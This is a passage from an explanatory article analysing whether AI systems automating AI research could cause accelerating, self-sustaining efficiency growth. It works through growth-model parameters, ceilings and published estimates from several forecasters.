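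This matters for AI because neural networks also give approximate answers. But only about a fifth of the 118 problems that Li and colleagues surveyed had gained significantly from approximation. They infer that many functions that AI systems learn will probably have no guarantee of accuracy. A network that does a fixed amount of computation can't solve every problem exactly, and for some problems it can't even give a good approximation.

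Those results limit what a network can do reliably with a given amount of computation. They don't establish how much computing power it takes to train a network as good as today's best. Nobody can prove the minimum computation needed for tasks such as writing good software or answering questions helpfully, because those tasks have no precise mathematical definition.

#### Limits on prediction and on efficiency

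Limits to data compression leave a similar gap. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a predictable word takes little space to record. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that no method can compress messages below a certain average length, which depends on how unpredictable they are. The same limit applies to prediction, and the 1.9 in the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted is an estimate of it.

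Shannon's limit caps how accurate a model can become, however much computing power it uses, but it does not show how far researchers could reduce the computing power needed for a given accuracy.

Training efficiency must have a ceiling too. If a model took 10²¹ operations to train, researchers can't improve efficiency more than 10²¹-fold, because training would then take less than one operation. At a threefold gain every year, they would reach even this unrealistically high limit in 44 years. The real ceiling must be much lower, since a model has to take in a lot of information to match one that knows a lot. How much lower is unknown, and forecasters' estimates are guesses.

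This ceiling applies to one fixed level of performance. Even after researchers can match GPT-2 with nearly the least compute possible, they can still find ways to train much more capable models with less compute. Those models have ceilings too, but we can learn little about them from past savings on GPT-2.

A ceiling would also be hard to detect from past growth. A simple way to model one is to multiply the growth rate in the law of motion by (1 − A/A_max), where A_max is the highest possible level of A. A technology at 1% of its ceiling then grows at 99% of its normal rate, a difference far too small to detect in current estimates of algorithmic progress. If the technology would triple every year without a ceiling, it would reach half its ceiling in just over four years, and would then be growing at half its normal rate.

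### Whether the limit has only moved

Neither Jones nor Crawford discusses the exchange in steps 1 to 6. The assessment below is this reference's own and applies their model to the reply.

Step 5, that research effort can't grow without limit, is true if people do all the research, but what follows from it depends on step 3. If ideas did not get harder to find, a fixed number of researchers could keep efficiency growing exponentially, at least until it neared a ceiling. If ideas do get harder to find, growth fades when the number of researchers is fixed. Step 6, that growth stays bounded, is therefore right if it refers to the growth rate, but finite research effort does not by itself put a ceiling on how good AI technology can become.

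The reply's other claim is that the limit has only moved. This has some merit, because some input has to keep growing to keep growth from fading, and computing power is one of the inputs. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, it is the only input, so the n in the sustainable growth rate is the growth rate of computing power for experiments. If that falls to zero, so does the sustainable growth rate. The limit has not moved in this model, because research effort and hardware are the same thing.

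Hardware can also limit growth again when research needs both people and chips. Suppose chips stay fixed while the number of researchers keeps growing. If the elasticity of substitution is 1 and computing power has a weight of two-thirds, the sustainable growth rate is only a third of that of a lab that expands both. If the elasticity is below 1, effort approaches a cap, such as the 5.7-fold cap in the earlier example, and growth fades to zero however many people join. If both inputs grow at different rates and the elasticity is still below 1, effort eventually grows at the slower rate.

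#### A rising price and a scarce input

Rising difficulty limits growth differently from a shortage of chips. Each doubling of efficiency costs more than the last, but a lab can keep making these gains as long as its budget keeps up with the cost. When chips are short, spending more on anything else won't help.

The reply treats rising difficulty and a hardware shortage as the same limit in two places, but either can be more severe, depending on which inputs keep growing. If all inputs stop growing, rising difficulty is worse because progress keeps slowing, whereas under a hardware shortage it would continue at a capped pace. If a lab can keep adding researchers but not chips, the hardware shortage may be worse.

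The table compares both limits with a true ceiling.

| | Scarce input | Rising difficulty | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What relieves it | More of that input, or ways to use less of it | More research effort, better tools, new approaches | Nothing, unless researchers change the goal |
| What happens if inputs stop growing | The pace stays at its cap | The pace fades | The pace drops as the ceiling gets close |
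| What a forecaster should watch | Chip supplies, and how long researchers wait for experiments | Growth in research effort, and effort per doubling of efficiency | Whether gains shrink even when effort rises sharply |

The two limits also differ in how suddenly they take effect. A cancelled chip delivery or a new export ban can hold back a lab within months, and a large delivery can remove that limit just as quickly. Ideas get harder to find from the first doubling, but a lab notices only when research effort stops growing fast enough to make up for it. How quickly progress then slows depends on β, so a forecaster who correctly predicts that growth will fade can still be off by decades about when.

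A lab may be limited by both scarce hardware and harder-to-find ideas, and its overall pace won't distinguish the two. Changing one input at a time is a better test. If more chips speed up research but more people don't, chips are scarce. If more of either helps, but each doubling still takes more effort than the last, rising difficulty is the better explanation. If neither helps, the lab may be near a ceiling, or it may lack another input, such as good data or time to finish slow experiments.

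## What changes when AI systems do the research

Step 5, that research effort can't grow without limit, assumes that people supply the effort and that it grows at a rate independent of AI progress. If AI systems do the research, progress increases the supply of effort. An improvement that halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher lets a lab run twice as many on the same chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that, with full automation, efficiency gains at today's pace would multiply this workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

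### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the loop with a toy model. A lab has one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the lab knows how to run AI researchers twice as efficiently, so it can run two on the same chips. How soon efficiency doubles again depends on how many more papers that takes.

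| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers at work | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Papers needed, if each doubling takes 3 times as many as the last | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Months this takes | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Papers needed, if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many as the last | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Months this takes | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the first, difficulty rises faster than the workforce grows, so progress slows. In the second, the workforce grows faster than difficulty rises, so efficiency doubles faster and faster and would become infinite after eight months if nothing else limited it. The pace would stay constant if each doubling of efficiency took twice as many papers as the last, because the workforce also doubles each time.

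The law of motion gives the same result in three steps:

1. The growth rate of efficiency is δ · R^λ · A^(−β), where R is research effort and A is efficiency.
2. With a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to efficiency, so R is a constant times A.
3. Replacing R with A gives growth rate = g₀ · A^(λ−β), where g₀ is the growth rate at the start and A starts at 1.

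The extra researchers raise the growth rate through λ, and the harder ideas lower it through β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β (r above 1) and fades if λ is smaller (r below 1). With a constant number of human researchers, the exponent was −β, so AI researchers offset rising difficulty by adding λ to it.

The table shows the effect for a lab whose efficiency is tripling every year when AI systems take over, with λ equal to 1.

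| r | Growth rate after efficiency doubles | Efficiency after 1 year | Efficiency after 3 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | halves | 2.1× | 4.3× | growth fades |
| 0.83 | falls by 13% | 2.7× | 13× | growth fades |
| 1 | stays the same | 3× | 27× | steady growth |
| 1.25 | rises by 15% | 3.5× | 217× | infinite after 4.6 years |
| 2 | rises by 41% | 4.9× | no finite value | infinite after 1.8 years |

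Even when r is below 1, the loop speeds up progress. With an r of 0.83, the lab's efficiency rises 41-fold in five years, compared with about 5-fold for a constant human workforce facing the same difficulty.

r determines whether growth accelerates, but how quickly it does so depends on the gap between λ and β. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about 1.5 years of full automation. Halving both λ and β would leave r unchanged but double that time. Their λ of 1.40, derived from past data, looks too high, so 1.5 years may be too short.

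The pace of progress at the moment of full automation also matters. Eth and Davidson consider a lab whose software is doubling every month at that point. With an r of 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress slows, but the lab still gets about a 30-fold improvement in under a year. With an r of 3, the doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### Whether r is high enough on a fixed stock of chips

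Past estimates of r describe human researchers with a rapidly growing supply of chips. Eth and Davidson first put r at roughly 1 to 4, partly because they allow for more than training efficiency. They count an improvement in an AI system's abilities as a doubling of software if it adds as much research output as running twice as many copies. They guess that including such improvements could double r, and that better use of finished models could double it again. They then cut the range to about 0.5 to 2 because a fixed stock of chips would limit experiments and remove the gains from ever larger training runs.

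That range includes both outcomes, and the threshold can also change. If the amount of experimental work stays fixed and the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 1, Ho and Whitfill's weight of one-third for labour raises the threshold for r from 1 to 3.

If better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, both inputs grow together and the threshold falls back to 1. Whether r is 1.2 or 1.9 therefore matters less than whether researchers can learn from small experiments or need ones close to the size of the largest training runs.

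### How fast and how far the loop could go

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, estimates how much progress the loop could bring before it runs out. The simulation begins when a lab replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and it holds chips fixed from then on. It runs many times, each time drawing its inputs at random from the ranges below.

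| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement before the ceiling, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of pace for each doubling of parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden's r already allows for labour being only one of two inputs, so growth accelerates when r is above 1. They start from 1.4, an estimate for computer vision, and raise it to 4 to allow for more capable models and better methods after pretraining. They then lower it to 1.2 because chips are fixed and because research will probably have become less productive by the time AI systems take it over. Several of these adjustments are large enough to move r across the threshold, and Davidson and Houlden say that guesswork significantly influences their results.

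#### The distance to the ceiling

The simulated ceiling is between a million (10⁶) and 10 million billion (10¹⁶) times the starting efficiency. To estimate it, Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with human learning. They assume that the first AI system able to automate research takes about 10²⁸ operations to train, and that a human brain uses about 10²⁴ in a lifetime. AI training could then become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched a person. Allowing for errors in both figures, they put the gap at a factor of between 100 and a million.

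They add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because human learning is itself inefficient. People spend only part of their time studying anything relevant to their work, much of the material they learn from is poorly presented, and evolution may not have found the best way to learn. The individual gains they list add up to as much as 14 orders of magnitude, which they reduce to 10 partly because some may overlap. For comparison, the computing power needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold, or just under three orders of magnitude, in seven years.

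In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. If it starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. With 11 orders of magnitude of improvement available, progress would stop accelerating after fewer than two. How quickly r falls is another guess, but the simulation shows that a distant ceiling can start to slow progress early.

#### What the simulation found

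Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that software alone would bring more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would bring more than ten. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent pace, when better software and more computing power contributed about equally. Three years of progress from software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software progress.

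The assumed range for the initial speed-up gives nearly the same odds by itself. If the pace jumps when AI systems take over and then stays constant, with no feedback and no ceiling, three years of progress in one year requires a sixfold speed-up. About 60% of the assumed range is above that.

| Outcome | Constant pace after the jump | Full simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress within 1 year | 60% | 57% |
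| 10 years of progress within 1 year | 17% | 18% |
| 3 years of progress within 4 months | 21% | 41% |
| 10 years of progress within 4 months | 0% | 12% |

Over a full year, feedback makes almost no difference to the odds, presumably because the runs in which progress accelerates offset those in which it slows. Feedback matters much more for short bursts of extreme speed. A large one-off jump would give much the same result over a year, so the 60% figure is only weak evidence about whether progress can sustain itself.

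The size of that jump is also uncertain. In one survey, five AI researchers gave estimates from 2-fold to 20-fold for overall progress. Davidson and Houlden chose a middle value of 8 for software, lower than most of their methods suggested, because less capable AI systems will already have found some of the easier improvements.

### Cheaper AI researchers and a larger share of the work

The models so far treat a better AI system as equivalent to a larger number of researchers. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of improvement:

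- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do at all.
- **Efficiency** is how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks.

Research requires all of its tasks, and extra work on one can only partly make up for too little work on another. The tasks that only people can do therefore limit total research output, however much AI labour a lab has. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, if AI systems can do half the tasks, the limit is about 6 times what the human researchers could do alone, and if they can do 90%, it is about 370 times.

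A lab that improves only efficiency runs into this cap. Improving only capability raises the cap, but the same amount of AI labour then has to cover more tasks. A software intelligence explosion therefore requires each doubling of cumulative research effort to at least double both efficiency and the cap. Tadepalli calls the number of doublings in each, per doubling of research effort, the efficiency returns and the capability returns, and both have to be above 1.

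#### The estimates

Tadepalli calculates the efficiency returns by dividing the growth of efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, by the growth of research staff, about 2.4-fold. He measures efficiency mainly by how much computing power AI systems need to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. This measure is more relevant here than training efficiency because the computing power each system uses determines how many AI researchers a lab can run.

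Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon and assumes that AI systems can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. He uses METR's timings of people on 96 tasks to estimate that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could still do. He attributes 46% of the horizon's past growth to software and the rest to computing power.

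| | Central estimate | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it has the lower returns in 80% of simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. An explosion occurs in 85% of simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency rates and in none with the slowest fifth.

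The central estimate of 1.07 is barely above the threshold and depends on counting only staff as research effort. If we also count computing power, using Ho and Whitfill's weights, effort has grown faster and the estimate falls to about 0.8. Because Tadepalli leaves out experiments, his result doesn't show whether labs would have enough chips to test the AI researchers' ideas. The result could also be too pessimistic, since his model treats AI systems with better research judgement than any person only as more efficient ones.

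### Arguments that the loop won't sustain itself

#### Rising difficulty

The philosopher David Thorstad has used the growing difficulty of finding ideas as an argument against the singularity hypothesis, the idea that self-improving AI would rapidly surpass people by a vast margin. *From AGI to ASI* cites his work to support the point that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. In hyperbolic growth, shown in the last two rows of the growth table, the growth rate rises with the level until the formula gives infinity.

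A post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, makes a similar argument against the mathematician I. J. Good's claim that machines designing better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. The post compares machine design to chess, where extra computing power brings diminishing returns. If a machine's rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence grows only slightly faster than linearly. Linear growth corresponds to r = 0.5 in the law of motion when λ = 1.

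The reply is that rising difficulty alone doesn't stop the loop. Ideas for better chips also got harder to find, yet r for chips was about 5. The outcome depends on how fast difficulty rises compared with the workforce, and the usual central estimates of r for AI are all above 0.5. But Eth and Davidson's range for a fixed stock of chips goes down to 0.5, so their evidence doesn't rule out the growth that the Princeton post describes.

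According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas recently found that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Their analysis, too, supports step 3 but doesn't establish that r is below 1.

#### Dividing up the work

Phil Trammell's July 2026 report challenges the formula. The usual models assume that a lab can divide research among any number of AI researchers, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a limit on how well researchers can work in parallel, so the outcome also depends on how quickly better technology raises that limit.

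Suppose efficiency quadruples, so a lab can run four times as many AI researchers, but it can find useful work for only twice as many. Useful effort then doubles once for every two doublings of efficiency, so r must exceed 2 for growth to accelerate. If the number of AI researchers the lab can use productively doesn't rise at all, growth fades as it would with a constant number of people.

Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that experiments with groups of AI agents already show such a limit. Extra agents help solve many problems faster, but the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop. He acknowledges that there is less experimental evidence than he would like. The same page mentions a possible counterexample. Many people attribute OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, to a large group of agents.

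The best reply is that AI researchers can become faster as well as more numerous. Speeding up researchers, unlike adding more of them, doesn't require the lab to divide the work further. In Davidson and Houlden's simple model, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, while having researchers think 30 times as fast makes progress 5.5 times as fast. They also suggest that AI systems could coordinate better than people by sharing their internal states directly instead of using language. Neither advantage helps much if the next step has to wait for a slow experiment.

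#### The strength of today's loop

In his September 2026 essay, Naam argues that, on current data, AI's recursive self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress and says he could be wrong, as many forecasters have been.

The loop can be too weak to sustain itself even if r is above 1, because a better AI system adds only a little to total research effort while people still do much of the work. Suppose r is 1.5, and doubling the efficiency of a lab's AI systems raises its research effort by 10%, or about 0.14 of a doubling. Each doubling of efficiency then produces only about a fifth of the next one, so the loop would have to be about five times as strong to sustain itself. With full automation, the same doubling of efficiency would double research effort and lead to one and a half further doublings.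 The loop could therefore become strong enough as AI systems take on more of the research, even if it is far too weak today.

Naam responds that full automation is a long way off and wouldn't remove diminishing returns anyway. His main evidence is OpenAI's record of how often its models complete research tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, they succeeded 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they reached 80% success on tasks of only about 15 minutes, but by a rule of thumb for converting capability scores into METR's time horizon, GPT-5.6 Sol should have reached 80% on tasks of about four hours.

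Naam accepts that the comparison is imperfect because METR's tasks differ from real research. If real tasks are harder by a constant factor, automation arrives later but advances just as quickly, and Tadepalli's capability returns don't change. They fall if the length of real research tasks that AI can handle is growing more slowly than METR's time horizon. With Tadepalli's other central values, the returns drop below 1 if that length takes more than about 15 months to double. Naam reports that OpenAI's results for July were similar to the seven-month average, which would be a serious problem for Tadepalli's estimate if it continued, but seven months is too short to establish that.

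Anthropic's figures have grown faster. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems, with people supervising only in broad terms, completed 1% of the company's research and development work in March 2026 and 26% by August. Naam points out that none of this work was fully autonomous. Both agree that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, but Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are probably getting close to that point.

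The writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI systems to advance in AI research as they have in mathematics, where they were unreliable at arithmetic in 2023 and solved a famous open problem about three years later. He thinks both fields contain many easy gains for anyone persistent enough to find them. But progress in mathematics is a doubtful guide to progress in AI research, because a computer can check a formal proof quickly and at little cost, while testing a new training method may require an expensive experiment.

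#### Measuring the whole loop

Part of the disagreement is over what people are trying to measure. In a METR note, *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the nine economists behind *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* complain that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things. Some use it for any help AI gives researchers, while others mean a runaway explosion.

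That paper, by Cunningham and colleagues, concentrates on the overall response of one quantity to another, such as how much faster AI improves when research effort rises. Tadepalli instead works out the strength of the loop from assumptions about tasks. He says his approach needs more assumptions but makes better use of historical data. Measuring the response directly would avoid guesses about which tasks are hard to automate, but a response measured while people still do much of the research could change as AI systems take over.

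Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms soon become useless without more training compute. The loop would then stop for lack of hardware, whatever the value of r. The MIT experiments suggest a milder problem, in which a lab that kept its training scale fixed would lose about half of the doublings in efficiency.

#### The time each cycle takes

In the formula, rounds of improvement can keep getting shorter without limit. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time each round takes rapidly approaches zero. That condition is hard to meet, because training a leading model can take three months or more.

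Eth and Davidson reply that labs could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, a lab could cut a training run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. It could also keep improving an existing model without training a new one from scratch.

Growth can still be extremely fast even if cycles never get shorter. Suppose each cycle takes three months, and the first doubles efficiency once, the second twice, the third three times, and so on. Efficiency rises about a thousandfold in the first year and nearly 70-billion-fold in two years. It never becomes infinite, but that makes little practical difference when growth is this fast.

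### What is left of the reply

If AI systems do the research, their total labour equals a lab's computing power multiplied by how efficiently it can run them. With fixed chips and a ceiling on efficiency, this labour can't grow forever, so step 5 is still true eventually. But it no longer describes a separate limit that holds progress back from the start, because each improvement increases the effort available for the next one.

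If r is below 1, growth fades much as it does with human researchers, though more slowly, and the technology keeps improving towards whatever ceiling it has. If r is above 1, growth accelerates until frictions outside the simple formula stop it. *From AGI to ASI* expects these frictions to bend the curve into an S shape long before it reaches infinity, but says that nobody knows when they will start to matter.

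A ceiling alone may be little help to a forecaster, because its height can have little effect on when a lab reaches it. If the lab with an r of 2 in the growth table follows the formula all the way to the ceiling, it reaches a ceiling of a million times its initial efficiency after about 22 months. It would reach a ceiling 10 billion times higher less than a day later.

No lab could improve that much in a day, because training and experiments take time. Fixed inputs like time would probably slow progress before an ultimate ceiling did, and so would limited computing power for experiments, tasks that only people can do, and the difficulty of dividing up the work. These limits could make the reply useful to a forecaster, because some could take effect soon after AI systems take over the research, or even before.

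Chips may not stay fixed either. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which advances in one field of research help others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and just 5% automation in other fields lead to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

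The practical value of the reply therefore depends on which limit comes first. If a shortage of experiments caps research effort at 5.7 times today's level, as in the earlier example, a forecaster has to allow for it from the first year. If the first serious limit is an efficiency ceiling a million times the starting level, growth is still bounded, but the bound is almost no help in forecasting the next two years.
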